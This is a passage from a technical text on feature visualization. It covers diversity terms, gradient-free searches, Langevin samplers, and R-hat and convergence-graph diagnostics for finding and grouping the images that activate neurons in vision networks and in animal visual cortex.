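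In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described in words what neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V1 and V4, prefer. They used *digital twins*, networks trained to predict each neuron's responses, to find the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million with the highest predicted responses for each neuron. A language model described these photographs and summarized what the neuron prefers, and an image generator then drew new pictures from the summary. For 96% of V4 neurons, the new pictures scored above the 95th percentile of natural-image responses, compared with about 10% for random photographs. So the summaries usually captured something the neuron responds to, but they may be incomplete. A neuron could have a second preference that never reached its top 15, and the new pictures would still score well.

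### Rewarding images for being different

A *diversity term* does not require any photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, the term compares images by their Gram matrices, an idea from artistic style transfer. For an image and a chosen layer, the entry for filters i and j is

G_ij = Σ over positions (response of filter i × response of filter j).

An entry is large when the two filters respond strongly in the same places. The similarity of images a and b is the cosine of the angle between their matrices, each written as a list of numbers. This cosine is 1 when the patterns are identical. The diversity term is minus the sum of these cosines over all pairs of images, and the optimizer maximizes it together with the unit's response.

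The term rewards differences in texture and in combinations of features, but gives almost no reward for moving the same pattern somewhere else. For example, take a layer with two filters and two positions. In image A, filter 1 has the responses (2, 0) and filter 2 has (0, 2), so they never respond in the same place. In image B, both filters have (2, 0). The Gram matrices, written as lists, are (4, 0, 0, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 4), and the cosine between them is 0.71. Swapping the two positions in image A leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so the cosine between the original and the swapped version is 1.

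With this term, channel 97 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet produced four kinds of curve, and channel 9 in mixed5a produced several kinds of ball.

Cadena and colleagues wanted to find exactly the changes that a Gram matrix ignores, such as shifting a set of stripes. They optimized six images together, starting from white noise, and maximized

Σ response(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · (smallest distance between any two images).

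P is the probability of the image under PixelCNN++, a model of natural images, and α is a small fixed weight. The distance is the straight-line distance between the two images' activations in the preceding convolutional layer, with every position kept separate. The weight λ sets how much variety counts relative to response.

### Why the smallest distance and not the average

A perfect complex cell responds equally to stripes at every phase (their position within one cycle of the pattern), and these phases can be pictured as points on a circle. Cadena and colleagues argued that maximizing the average distance between images would put half of them at one phase and half at the opposite phase, so the set would contain only two different images.

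Their example is not quite right. If distance is the angle between two phases, six evenly spaced images and two piles of three have the same average distance, so maximizing the average favors neither. With straight-line distance on the circle, the evenly spaced images have the higher average. Piling up becomes a problem when the range of tolerated changes has two ends, as when an object's size can vary between a minimum and a maximum. The table gives the calculated values for six images.

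| Possible images | Arrangement | Average distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, by angle | evenly spaced | 108° | 60° |
| Circle, by angle | two piles | 108° | 0° |
| Circle of radius 1, straight-line | evenly spaced | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| Circle of radius 1, straight-line | two piles | 1.20 | 0 |
| Line from 0 to 1 | evenly spaced | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Line from 0 to 1 | two piles | 0.60 | 0 |

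The smallest distance is always zero for piles, so their conclusion holds even though the example doesn't fully support it. At each step, the smallest-distance term pushes apart the two images that are currently most alike. The Gram-matrix term adds up similarities over all pairs, so it can also favour piles.

### What the smallest-distance term found

Cadena and colleagues first tested the method on a model of the slightly uneven complex cell described earlier, for which the right answer is the full range of phases. With λ at zero, which amounts to six plain restarts, four of the six images were the same, all at the cell's best phase. With λ at 2, the six images spread evenly over all phases. At higher values, some of the images were no longer good stimuli for the cell.

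To choose the weight λ, they tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time. For each unit, they kept the largest value at which the six images' average response stayed above a floor. For the model complex cell, the floor was 80% of the maximum, because its response falls to that level at its worst phase. No such figure is known for a unit in a trained network, so they chose 90% after looking at the images.

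They then studied all 256 units of layer conv3_1 in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The smallest distance between any two of a unit's images at least doubled, and for some units it grew by a factor of 100, while the average response fell by no more than 10%. The method could not do this in networks with the same architecture but random weights, so training produced most of the units' tolerance for such varied images.

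The factor of 100 is the ratio of the smallest distance with the term to the smallest distance without it. If two of the six plain restarts land on nearly the same image, the smallest distance without the term is close to zero, so almost any spreading makes the ratio enormous. This happened with the model complex cell, where four restarts landed on the same image. A large ratio therefore shows that plain restarts missed some of the unit's tolerance, but a unit with a ratio of 100 doesn't necessarily respond to a wider range of images than a unit with a ratio of 10.

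One conv3_1 unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the grid's position or rotation. Another responded only when the lower half of its patch contained a circular shape, which could be many colours and a range of sizes. The pixel-by-pixel average of two images usually activated units of the second kind strongly too, but not grid-like units, because averaging two shifted grids destroys the grid.

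In the early layers of ResNet-50, images at the same 90% floor were less varied on average, and almost no unit tolerated arbitrary shifts of a texture. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and classify it about equally well, so the tolerance that the method finds depends on the network, not just on the training images.

### Newer searches

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) extended the method to digital twins of mouse neurons. They found one best image for each neuron, made 20 copies with different added noise, and optimized the copies to differ from one another. The objective penalized an image only if its response fell below 85% of the best image's response, so above that level further optimization could focus on variety. They then chose the largest diversity weight that kept all 20 images above 85%.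 This is stricter than requiring the average to stay above 85%, since six images can average 90% while one of them is at 40%.

Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but accepted any piece of a certain texture in the other part, which a single best image can't show. When shown to live mice, the varied images produced about 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than predicted. Images that were closer to the best image, but differed from it in random directions, produced only 55% of the varied images' response. The search had therefore found particular changes that the neurons tolerate better than smaller, random ones.

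Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that needs no gradients. This makes it usable in principle on real neurons, where an experimenter can measure responses but can't compute derivatives. It begins with one reference image, normally the unit's best, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 50 random codes and turn them into pictures with an image generator.
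2. For each picture, measure its distance from the reference image, either in pixels or in a chosen layer of the network. Also measure how far the unit's response is from its response to the reference.
3. Rank the pictures. One picture beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Among pictures that don't beat each other, the one with the closer response ranks higher.
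4. Use the best 30% to decide where to draw the next 50 codes, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

Ranking on both measures separately removes the need to choose λ. Tausani and colleagues ran this ten times for each of 77 output units of a ResNet50 that had undergone *adversarial training*, which makes a network harder to fool with small changes. With distance measured in pixels, the final images were at an average distance of 271 from the reference. For images of that size, this is equivalent to changing every colour value by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 (by calculation). The unit's response fell by 34% on average, far more than the 10% or 15% allowed in the other two studies, so some of the extra distance comes from a looser standard. Most of the images still scored within the top 0.1% of natural images.

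As a check, they repeated the search with only the goal of matching the response. The unit responded strongly to the resulting images, but they were about as far from the reference as the random starting images. This search behaved like a set of plain restarts, so the original search got further from the reference because it also had the goal of moving away from it.

The kind of variety depended on where they measured distance. Measuring it in pixels mainly produced changes in brightness and contrast. Measuring it in a middle layer produced changes in texture and colour, and in a deep layer, changes in viewpoint or the number of objects. We therefore can't say how varied the images that activate a unit are without first choosing a measure of difference.

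Stretch-and-Squeeze pushes each image away from the reference but not away from the images from other runs, so ten runs can all end far from the reference and close to each other. This happened to some extent with pixel distance in an ordinarily trained ResNet50, where the average distance between two results was only 0.69 times the distance between two photographs of the same class. With a middle layer, it was 1.24 times.

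| | VGG-19 units (2018) | Mouse neurons (2026) | ResNet50 outputs (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per unit | 6, optimized together | 20, optimized together | 10, from separate runs |
| Start | white noise | best image plus noise | random generator codes |
| Distance measured in | preceding layer | pixels | pixels or a chosen layer |
| Response | average at least 90% of maximum | each at least 85% of best | 34% average drop (pixels) |

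All of these methods return a handful of separate images. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) point out that such images are isolated measurements from a continuous range. An earlier method from the same group learns the range itself, so a researcher can move along it and generate new images that produce nearly the same response. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues tested that method on a model of macaque V1 in *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*. It suits a smooth tolerance, such as tolerance to phase, but is less obviously suited to a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers also need a separate test to determine whether a set of varied images is connected at all.

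### Diversity terms can miss a separate peak

Diversity terms are better at spreading images around one peak than at finding another. The invented two-peak unit from the previous section, with a tall peak of 8 at (4, 0) and a short peak of 4.5 at (0, 3), shows why. Suppose we optimize two images together and add λ times the distance between them to the objective.

By calculation, once λ is above 0.7, the best possible pair has one image near each peak. But if both images start on the tall peak's side of the border, gradient ascent moves them to opposite sides of the tall peak, each at a distance λ from the top. The border is 3.2 from the top, so neither image can cross it until λ exceeds 3.2, when each has lost 64% of its objective. A rule that allows a 10% loss would stop at a λ of about 1.3 and miss the short peak.

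Real image objectives are messier, and a diversity term can sometimes find quite separate things. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* produced both cars and animal faces for channel 55. But a diverse batch that shows only cats is weak evidence that the unit responds only to cats.

The risk of missing other peaks is greatest when every image starts from the same peak, as in the main method of Ding and colleagues. They repeated the search from different starting images and got very similar sets, so a missed peak is less likely for their neurons. Units in deep layers of a classifier often respond to unrelated things, so for these it would be safer to start each image in the batch from a different cluster of photographs and then add the diversity term. Starting from a cluster can put an image on the far side of a border, and the term can then show how much the image can vary there while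 the unit still responds.

### Costs of widening the search

Pushing the images to differ can add details unrelated to the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports that stray eyes sometimes appear for this reason. The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For the channel that responds to balls, the diverse images didn't separate neatly into a football, a golf ball and a tennis ball. Clusters of photographs tend to differ in more natural ways.

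Photographs have the opposite weakness, because the starts they provide are limited to what the collection contains. Ding and colleagues searched 41 million pieces of natural photographs for ones that activated their neurons at least 85% as much as the best image. Only 0.006% did, and 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such pieces. The pieces looked like the optimized images but varied less. A starting photograph can be a weaker stimulus, since the optimizer will improve it, but clustering the collection won't lead to a peak if no photograph lies in that peak's basin. Clustering can also miss a response that the collection does contain if it is weaker than the unit's main response, because its photographs may not make the top 1,000 selected in the first step.

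Both remedies also produce counts that no longer measure how often random starts lead to each image. If a diverse batch of six contains three cats and three cars, that split depends on λ, the distance measure and the batch size. With cluster starts, the researcher has chosen one start per cluster, so a count of seven whole peppers out of ten applies only to those ten starts. Separate runs of Stretch-and-Squeeze are independent, so their frequencies are meaningful, but they only measure how often Stretch-and-Squeeze finds each image.

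It makes sense to run the plain restarts first, count them, and keep every later image in a separate set labelled with the search that produced it. Suppose 59 plain restarts give only cats, and a cluster start then gives a car that activates the unit almost as strongly. The unit responds to cars, but cars still make up at most about 5% of what plain restarts produce.

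## Running samplers and checking whether the chains agree

The counts from restarts, diverse batches and cluster starts all depend on how the search began. A correct sampler removes that dependence if it runs for long enough, and visits each kind of image in proportion to its probability under a stated density. But it is hard to know how long is enough. A sampler can stay near its starting image for a whole run, and its output then depends on the start as much as an ordinary restart's does. Researchers therefore run several *chains*, sequences of images in which each image is a noisy step from the last, and check whether they agree.

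### From climbing to sampling

The basic method, Metropolis–Hastings, needs only a density p(x) and random noise. The sampler adds noise to the current image x to propose a new image x′. If x′ is more probable than x, the chain moves there. If x′ is less probable, the chain moves with probability p(x′)/p(x) and otherwise stays at x. For example, it accepts a proposal half as probable as x half the time. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability. The method is slow for images, because almost any random change to a good image makes it worse.

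The Langevin method speeds this up by adding a step uphill:

new x = x + (σ²/2) ∇log p(x) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The size of the noise has to suit the size of the step. If the noise is too small, the chain stays too close to the peaks, and if it is too large, the chain spreads out too far. The exact version also accepts or rejects each proposal, using a ratio that corrects for the proposals' bias toward moving uphill.

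Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used this method to put activation maximization into a common framework with sampling. Their density is the product introduced earlier, p(x) for natural images times the classifier's p(y|x) for a class y such as "volcano". By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(x|y), the density of images of that class, so the gradient of log p(x|y) is ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x). Nguyen and colleagues put this sum into the Langevin step, left out the accept/reject test and gave each term its own multiplier:

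new x = x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise with standard deviation ε₃.

The ε₁ term moves the image towards natural images of any kind, and the ε₂ term moves it towards a stronger response from the classifier. The noise lets the chain reach different images. To study a hidden unit, one can replace p(y|x) with the exponential of the unit's response divided by a temperature, which gives the activation-weighted density.

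Ordinary activation maximization is the case where ε₃ = 0. With no image model, the three multipliers are (0, 1, 0). With a penalty on squared pixel values, they are (λ, 1, 0), because the penalty amounts to assuming that natural images follow a bell curve around the average image.

Adding some noise to the loop is not enough to make its images draws from p(x|y). Leaving out the accept/reject test introduces an error that grows with the step. For a bell curve with variance 1, the chain settles (by calculation) at a variance of 1.07 if σ = 0.5, and at 1.33 if σ = 1. Separate multipliers change the density itself. For small steps, the chain samples from a density proportional to

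p(x)^(2ε₁/ε₃²) · p(y|x)^(2ε₂/ε₃²),

which equals p(x|y) only if ε₁ and ε₂ are both ε₃²/2. Nguyen and colleagues chose separate multipliers because they worked better in practice, and they describe the result as an approximate sampler.

Some of the usual regularizers also make it hard to write down the density that the chain samples. A penalty on pixel values corresponds to an explicit p(x), but jittering the image at every step doesn't.

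### What early image samplers did

Nguyen and colleagues first reproduced their earlier method, which searches an image generator's codes without adding noise. It kept reaching the same mode from different random starts, and running it for many more steps returned the same image. For the output "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the images nearly always showed a close-up of one plant against a green background. They resembled the nine training photographs that activated the output most strongly, but random photographs of cardoons were much more varied.

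The first sampler they tried worked directly on pixels. Its image model was a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from images. If r(x) is the cleaned-up version of x and s is the standard deviation of the noise used in training, then (r(x) − x)/s² approximates ∇log p(x), so the sampler doesn't need to compute p(x). The chain changed only slightly over hundreds of steps, and its images grew blurry. Calculated from the published settings, the weight of the classifier's term relative to the image model's was about 150 times what it would be in p(x|y).

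Chains moved faster when they ran on the generator's codes and used a learned model of which codes are realistic. But the variant with the best images used noise of only 10⁻¹⁷. By the formula above, noise this small raises the classifier's probability to a power of about 2 × 10³⁴. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, adding a number that small to a value near 1 changes nothing. So in practice this variant is an optimizer, and the variety in its images comes from something other than the noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that more noise often made the images worse without making the chain move faster.

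The images are still informative. For a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier work had called a face detector, the method produced human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. Anyone can run each image through the network to confirm that it activates the unit. The proportions of each kind of image are much less informative. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues ran ten chains of 200 steps to show the variety within a class, and discarded every image to which the classifier gave a probability below 0.97.

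Around the same time, Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud's *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference* kept the accept/reject test and sampled codes for the same generator. The chains produced more varied scenes, including a beacon with a sunset and a lipstick surrounded by other make-up, but needed 6,000 iterations, compared with 200 for the original optimization. For some of these images, including the lipstick, the sampler clipped the codes to a fixed range after the test, so the test no longer guarantees the right distribution.

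### Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, built a sampler specifically for studying units. They called it Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization, or LDAM. Its target is

P(x) ∝ exp[(f(x) + Σ λᵢRᵢ(x)) / T],

where f(x) is the unit's response, T is the temperature, and each Rᵢ is a score for how acceptable the image is, with weight λᵢ. This is the activation-weighted density, except that R is a reward here instead of a penalty. The algorithm is:

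1. Start from a random image, with a velocity of zero.
2. Compute the gradients of the response and of each Rᵢ.
3. Add them together, each Rᵢ with its weight, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Call the sum g.
4. Set the velocity to γ times the old velocity plus β times g.
5. Add the velocity to the image, record the result as a sample, and go back to step 2.

The user discards images until the response has passed a threshold and stabilized. For R, Jiang and colleagues used either a penalty on squared pixel values or a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real images from the sampler's. A heavily weighted discriminator tended to trap the chain in one kind of image, so they reduced its weight while exploring. The user can also raise the temperature to free the chain, then lower it again. In a single run on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs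 in ten classes, the sampler produced varied images of boats.

Jiang and colleagues say that restarts aren't guaranteed to cover all the images that activate a unit, whereas their sampler, LDAM, is, "although without precise time bounds". Without a time bound, the guarantee gives almost no assurance about a run of a few thousand steps. In the invented two-peak unit from earlier, a chain must drop at least 5.12 below the top of the tall peak to leave it. The typical wait before a chain escapes grows roughly like exp(5.12/T), so lowering T from 1 to 0.1 makes it about 10²⁰ times as long.

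The guarantee also applies to a simpler algorithm than the one they ran. T appears in the density but not in the five steps, so the noise has to be set to match it. Without momentum (γ = 0), a short calculation gives σ = √(2T/β), which is about 14 for T = 1 and β = 0.01. LDAM lets σ and β be set independently. It also rescales the discriminator's gradient and retrains the discriminator during the run, so the target density keeps changing. Jiang and colleagues sometimes average successive images to make them clearer, but an average isn't a draw from the density.

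LDAM is best used for exploration. Anyone who wants to claim that their images are samples at a particular temperature should then fix every setting, start new chains and keep only the images from those chains.

### Comparing chains with R-hat

The standard check on such chains is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It compares the differences between chains with the variation inside each chain. It works on one number per image, such as the unit's response or a score for how cat-like the image is. For chains of N images each, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

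R-hat = √[ ((N − 1)/N · W + V) / W ],

which is close to √(1 + V/W) when the chains are long. If all the chains sample the same distribution, their means nearly coincide, V is almost zero, and R-hat is close to 1.

Suppose two long chains have means of 0 and 3, and each has a variance of 1. The overall mean is 1.5, so V = (1.5² + 1.5²)/(2 − 1) = 4.5, and R-hat = √5.5, or about 2.35. Analysts now usually cut each chain in half first, because comparing the halves reveals a chain that is still drifting. The four halves have means of 0, 0, 3 and 3, so V = 3 and R-hat = 2.

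Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, showed that this version can miss serious problems. In one simulation with four chains, they gave one chain a third of the variance of the others. R-hat stayed near 1 because it measures differences between the chains' means. In another, the values came from a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance, and shifting one chain by two units made no visible difference to R-hat.

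Their remedy has two parts. *Rank normalization* replaces each value with its rank r among all S values from all the chains, and then converts the rank to a score

z = Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8)/(S − 1/4)),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve that has the stated fraction of the curve below it. Extreme values can no longer dominate. *Folding* repeats the calculation with each value's distance from the overall median, which catches a chain that varies too little or too much. The reported R-hat is the larger of the two results.

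Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and using the results only if R-hat is below 1.01. The older threshold was 1.1, but they found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains have converged. By calculation, R-hat (before rank normalization) for two long chains with equal variances exceeds 1.1 once their means are about 0.8 standard deviations apart, and exceeds 1.01 at about 0.25.

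With rank normalization, two long chains of equal length that don't overlap give an R-hat of about 1.83 however far apart they are, so a large R-hat doesn't measure how different two groups of images are. A small R-hat can mislead if it is computed from the wrong property of the image. If one chain shows only cats and another only cars, and both produce responses of around 10, R-hat for the response will be close to 1. The check therefore has to include numbers that describe what the images look like.

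### Endpoints need chains of their own

R-hat does not apply to the endpoints of ordinary restarts. A restart without noise stops at one image, so the formula divides by a within-run variance of zero. Using all the images along the climb wouldn't help, because their variance reflects the distance travelled, not the spread of any density. We can compute R-hat once we start short chains, with noise, from each endpoint.

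Short chains can fail the test even when nothing is wrong. *Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) shows that even when chains no longer depend on their starting points, their expected R-hat is about √(1 + 1/E) or more. E is the *effective sample size* of one chain, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average. If E is 10, the expected R-hat is at least about 1.05, and E must reach about 50 before it can fall to 1.01.

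They propose running several chains from each starting point and treating them as one *superchain*. Averaging over m chains divides the random part of the superchain's variance by m. It doesn't reduce the part that comes from the shared start, which is what we want to detect. Nested R-hat is then

√(1 + variance between superchains / variance within superchains).

In a test on a two-dimensional distribution with 512 chains, one draw per chain was enough for the target accuracy, but ordinary R-hat could remain above 1.01 after 1,000 steps. Nested R-hat, with four groups of 128 chains, was close to 1. Its threshold still needs some care because, if each chain contributes a single image, the expected nested R-hat can't fall below √(1 + 1/m), where m is the number of chains per endpoint. With 16 chains per endpoint, that minimum is about 1.03.

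This design suits feature visualization because each endpoint can serve as a starting point. The number of endpoints matters as well as the number of chains from each, because two or three endpoints may all lie in the same basin.

Particle physicists already use a similar procedure. In *Truncated Partial-Wave Analysis for η-photoproduction observables via Bayesian Statistics*, Kroenert, Wunderlich and colleagues (2023) had a model in which several quite different sets of parameters fit the same measurements. They ran an optimizer from many starts, removed duplicate solutions and started ten chains from each remaining one. They then grouped the chains by the distribution of their samples and computed R-hat within each group.

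Some chains quickly left the optimum where they had started, and some optima had no matching peak in the sampled distributions. An endpoint in feature visualization could likewise be the top of a spike so narrow that almost none of the probability mass lies near it. In other cases, a few chains crossed between two modes while the rest did not, which pushed R-hat for their group far above 1.01. One group contained a single chain, so Kroenert and colleagues couldn't compute R-hat for it.

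### The MCMC convergence graph

A large R-hat over all the chains doesn't show how they disagree. Half of them may have settled in each of two modes, one may have got stuck, or none of them may be exploring properly. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, separate these cases by comparing chains in pairs. (MCMC stands for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of samplers described here.) The method, published in September 2026, works as follows:

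1. Run n chains and compute R-hat for every pair.
2. Draw each chain as a dot, and join two dots with an edge if their R-hat is below a threshold ρ. The default is 1.05, slightly looser than 1.01 because an R-hat from only two chains is noisier.
3. Find the connected groups. Two chains belong to the same group if a path of edges links them, even if they have no edge of their own.
4. Let K be the number of groups with at least two chains, and I the number of isolated chains, which have no edges.

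Suppose chains 1 and 2 explore one region and chains 3 to 6 explore another. The graph has two groups, so K = 2 and I = 0. Gu and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| K = 1, I = 0 | All chains agree. They have explored one mode, or they move freely among several. |
| K ≥ 2, I = 0 | Each group has explored a different mode. |
| I ≥ 1 | An isolated chain has found a mode of its own, or has failed to explore properly. |

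If each chain stays in one mode and explores all of it, the groups provably match the explored modes as the chains grow longer, for any threshold close enough to 1.

If there are M modes, at least 2M chains are necessary for every mode to get two. That is a minimum, and usually far too few. If each chain is equally likely to land in any mode, the expected number of isolated chains is

n(1 − 1/M)^(n−1).

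For eight chains and three modes, this is 8 × (2/3)⁷, or 0.47. The following table extends the calculation for three equally likely modes.

| Chains | Expected isolated chains | Chance that every mode gets at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.79 | 12% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 45% |
| 12 | 0.14 | 84% |
| 24 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

An experiment by Gu and colleagues fits these figures. They sampled a distribution with three equal peaks, using up to 100 chains and ten random seeds. With 23 or more chains, the graph found all three peaks for every seed.

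Adding chains takes more computing time and also makes it more likely that at least one gets stuck. If each chain has a 1% risk of getting stuck, at least one isolated chain appears in 8% of runs with eight chains and in 63% of runs with 100. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest plotting K and the isolated share I/n for increasing numbers of chains and looking for a plateau in K. They also suggest trying several thresholds, which requires no new sampling. When they made the three peaks somewhat wider, the graph still had the right number of groups at a threshold of 1.05, but some chains remained isolated until the threshold exceeded 1.11.

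When each sample consists of several numbers, the method makes one graph per number. The *intersection graph* keeps an edge between two chains only if they agree on every number, and the *union graph* keeps it if they agree on at least one. Comparing these two graphs can be informative. In a model of how the anaesthetic remifentanil spreads through the body, eight chains split into groups of five and three. They agreed on how fast the body eliminates the drug but disagreed on the rates of exchange with two other compartments. The two groups were the same solution with the compartments' labels swapped. An image sampler's chains could split similarly, with some producing a cat facing left and others a cat facing right.

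### A proposal for images

The worked examples of Gu and colleagues include no images, so using the graph for feature visualization is a proposal. It could go like this:

1. State the density, including the unit, the regularizer, the temperature and any limits on the images.
2. Collect starting images from plain restarts, and also from clusters of photographs and diverse batches.
3. Start several chains from each one, with different noise and fixed settings, and discard the first part of each chain.
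4. Convert every remaining image to an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a network that gives similar lists to similar images. Reduce it to a few numbers, chosen in advance, and add the unit's response.
5. Compute R-hat for every pair of chains on each number, and draw the intersection graph.
6. Repeat with chains twice as long, and with other thresholds.

Mixing different kinds of start in step 2 gives the chains a better chance of finding modes that starts from random noise rarely reach. The mix would spoil a count of restarts, but it does no harm to a sampler that runs long enough for its samples to stop depending on where it started.

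The embedding has to be short because the intersection graph joins two chains only if they agree on every number in it. Suppose two chains in the same mode have a 1% chance of disagreeing on any one number. If these disagreements are independent, the pair loses its edge 5% of the time with five numbers, 39% of the time with 50, and 99% of the time with 512. The choice of embedding also determines which differences count, as it does with the diversity terms.

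The hardest problem is telling separate modes from slow chains. Suppose ten starting images all lie on one broad ridge, such as the range of stripe positions that a complex cell responds to. If the chains hardly move, the four chains from each start will agree with one another and disagree with all the rest. The graph then has K = 10 and I = 0, which the table of regimes lists as ten modes. The theorem doesn't apply because none of the chains has explored its whole mode. With one chain per start, the same slowness would produce ten isolated chains.

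This is why step 6 doubles the length of the chains. If K falls from ten to four, some of the groups were parts of the same mode. If K stays the same, the case for separate modes is stronger but not conclusive, because a chain that moves very slowly won't have gone far even in twice as many steps. The pixel-space chains of Nguyen and colleagues moved so little in hundreds of steps that pixel runs of that length will probably reflect the starting images more than the unit. Chains on a generator's codes should move faster, but they can only reach images the generator can make.

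### Modes that every chain misses

Chains can agree even when they have all missed a mode. If every chain starts in the same basin and stays there, R-hat will be close to 1 and the graph will show a single group, just as if there were no other modes. For example, if a mode attracts 5% of random starts and chains rarely cross between modes, eight chains started from random noise will all miss it 66% of the time.

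Margossian and colleagues add that varied starts are important even when there is only one peak. Chains that all start in nearly the same wrong place can move together and agree throughout. R-hat is reliable only if the starts are spread widely enough relative to their average distance from the right answer. For images, this is a reason not to start every chain from the endpoint with the strongest response.

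No diagnostic based on the chains alone can rule out that they missed a mode. In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) recommend exploring with many runs from widely spread starts, and they don't expect the chains to agree or to find every mode.

### Modes without weights

Even after the chains find the modes, we don't know how much of the density each mode holds. When chains stay where they start, the number of chains in a group depends on where the chains started and on the sampler. Gu and colleagues warn against using group sizes as weights. In one of their tests, the density had two equal peaks, but the eight chains split five to three. If six of eight image chains show cats and two show cars, cats don't necessarily hold 75% of the activation-weighted density.

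A mode's weight is the total density over its whole region, so it depends on the peak's width as well as its height, and in high dimensions width can matter more than anything else. Take two bell-shaped peaks of equal height in the 150,000-dimensional space of 224 × 224 colour images. If one peak is 1% narrower in every direction, it holds less of the density by a factor of about 10⁶⁵⁵. Weights based on a few chains or on peak heights could therefore be wrong by almost any amount. A run can supply the weights if its chains cross between the modes many times in both directions. Parallel tempering, which runs copies of the sampler at several temperatures and lets them swap images, is one way to encourage these crossings, but Gu and colleagues note that even such methods can leave distant modes unexplored.

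Yao and colleagues offer another way to combine chains that don't mix, called *stacking*. Their setting is statistics, where each sample is a set of parameters for a model of some observed data. They group the chains, optionally with R-hat, and estimate how well each group predicts each data point when that point is left out. They then choose weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1 and maximize

Σ over data points of log(Σ over groups of w_k × probability that group k gives to the point).

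Stacking weights measure usefulness for prediction, and they can differ greatly from the share of the density. In one example, half the data came from around 10 and half from around −10, but the model allowed only one centre. With 100 data points, almost all of the density was at the positive centre, because the sample happened to fit it slightly better. Stacking gave that centre a weight of 0.52, which described the data far better. Yao and colleagues consider this difference an advantage, since a model that can't fit both halves of the data is wrong in any case.

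Stacking can't be applied directly to feature visualization, which normally has no observed data to predict. A researcher could supply data, for example by collecting photographs that strongly activate the unit and weighting the groups to predict them. If 90% of the photographs showed cars, the car visualizations would get most of the weight, even if they held a tiny share of the activation-weighted density.

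## Grouping the images and testing whether the groups are separate

Deciding by eye which endpoints are alike, after seeing the results, is risky, because someone who expects cats and cars will tend to sort the doubtful images into cats and cars. The following procedure fixes most of the choices in advance:

1. Drop failed runs by a rule written down before the first run, and report how many it removed.
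2. Convert each remaining endpoint to an embedding.
3. Choose a distance between embeddings and cluster the endpoints.
4. Check whether the groups survive resampling and a second embedding.
5. Look for a path from one group to another along which the response stays high.

Clustering can show that two sets of images look different, but only searching for a path between them tests whether they are separate modes, because a mode is a region separated from others by weaker responses.

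### Dropping failed runs

When deciding which runs failed, it is safer to compare each endpoint with something other than the best endpoint. For example, a run could count as failed if its final response is below the 99th percentile of the unit's responses to ordinary photographs. Dropping every endpoint whose response is below 60% of the best one can remove a real peak. In the invented two-peak unit, the responses at the peaks are 16 and 9, so this rule would delete the half of the restarts that reached the short peak. A run whose response is still rising quickly at the last step should be given more steps rather than deleted.

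### Measuring how alike two images are

*Pixel distance* is the simplest measure and usually the worst. If an image of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave is shifted by half a cycle, the original is twice as far in pixel distance from the shifted copy as from a plain grey image. Pixel distance would therefore put the endpoints of a complex cell in different groups, even though the cell responds to the stripes wherever they fall. It can also group a cat with a car if both images have the same layout of light and dark.

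*The studied network's own activations* are unaffected by many such differences, but they reflect everything in the image, including things the unit doesn't respond to. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) clustered the 100 photographs that most strongly activated each neuron in the second-to-last layer of several ResNets. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its photographs had very different activations because a few also contained boats or aeroplanes. For other neurons, many of the top photographs came from a single class, such as "custard apple". Those photographs formed one cluster, and all the others formed the second.

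Their remedy was to weight each activation in the layer below by its effect on the unit:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂a/∂Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the activation of lower neuron i and a is the unit's response. If a boat detector has an activation of 5 but changing it has no effect on the unit, its R is zero and the boat drops out of the comparison. Clustering by R gave better-separated groups than clustering by activations, although photographs from a single class still clumped together for a few neurons.

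*An outside model's features* come from a network with no connection to the unit. Two common choices are CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Dreyer and colleagues used both to judge their groups, and found a case where CLIP was probably wrong. CLIP put dogs and toy windmills in separate clusters, but the neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dog ears and windmills.

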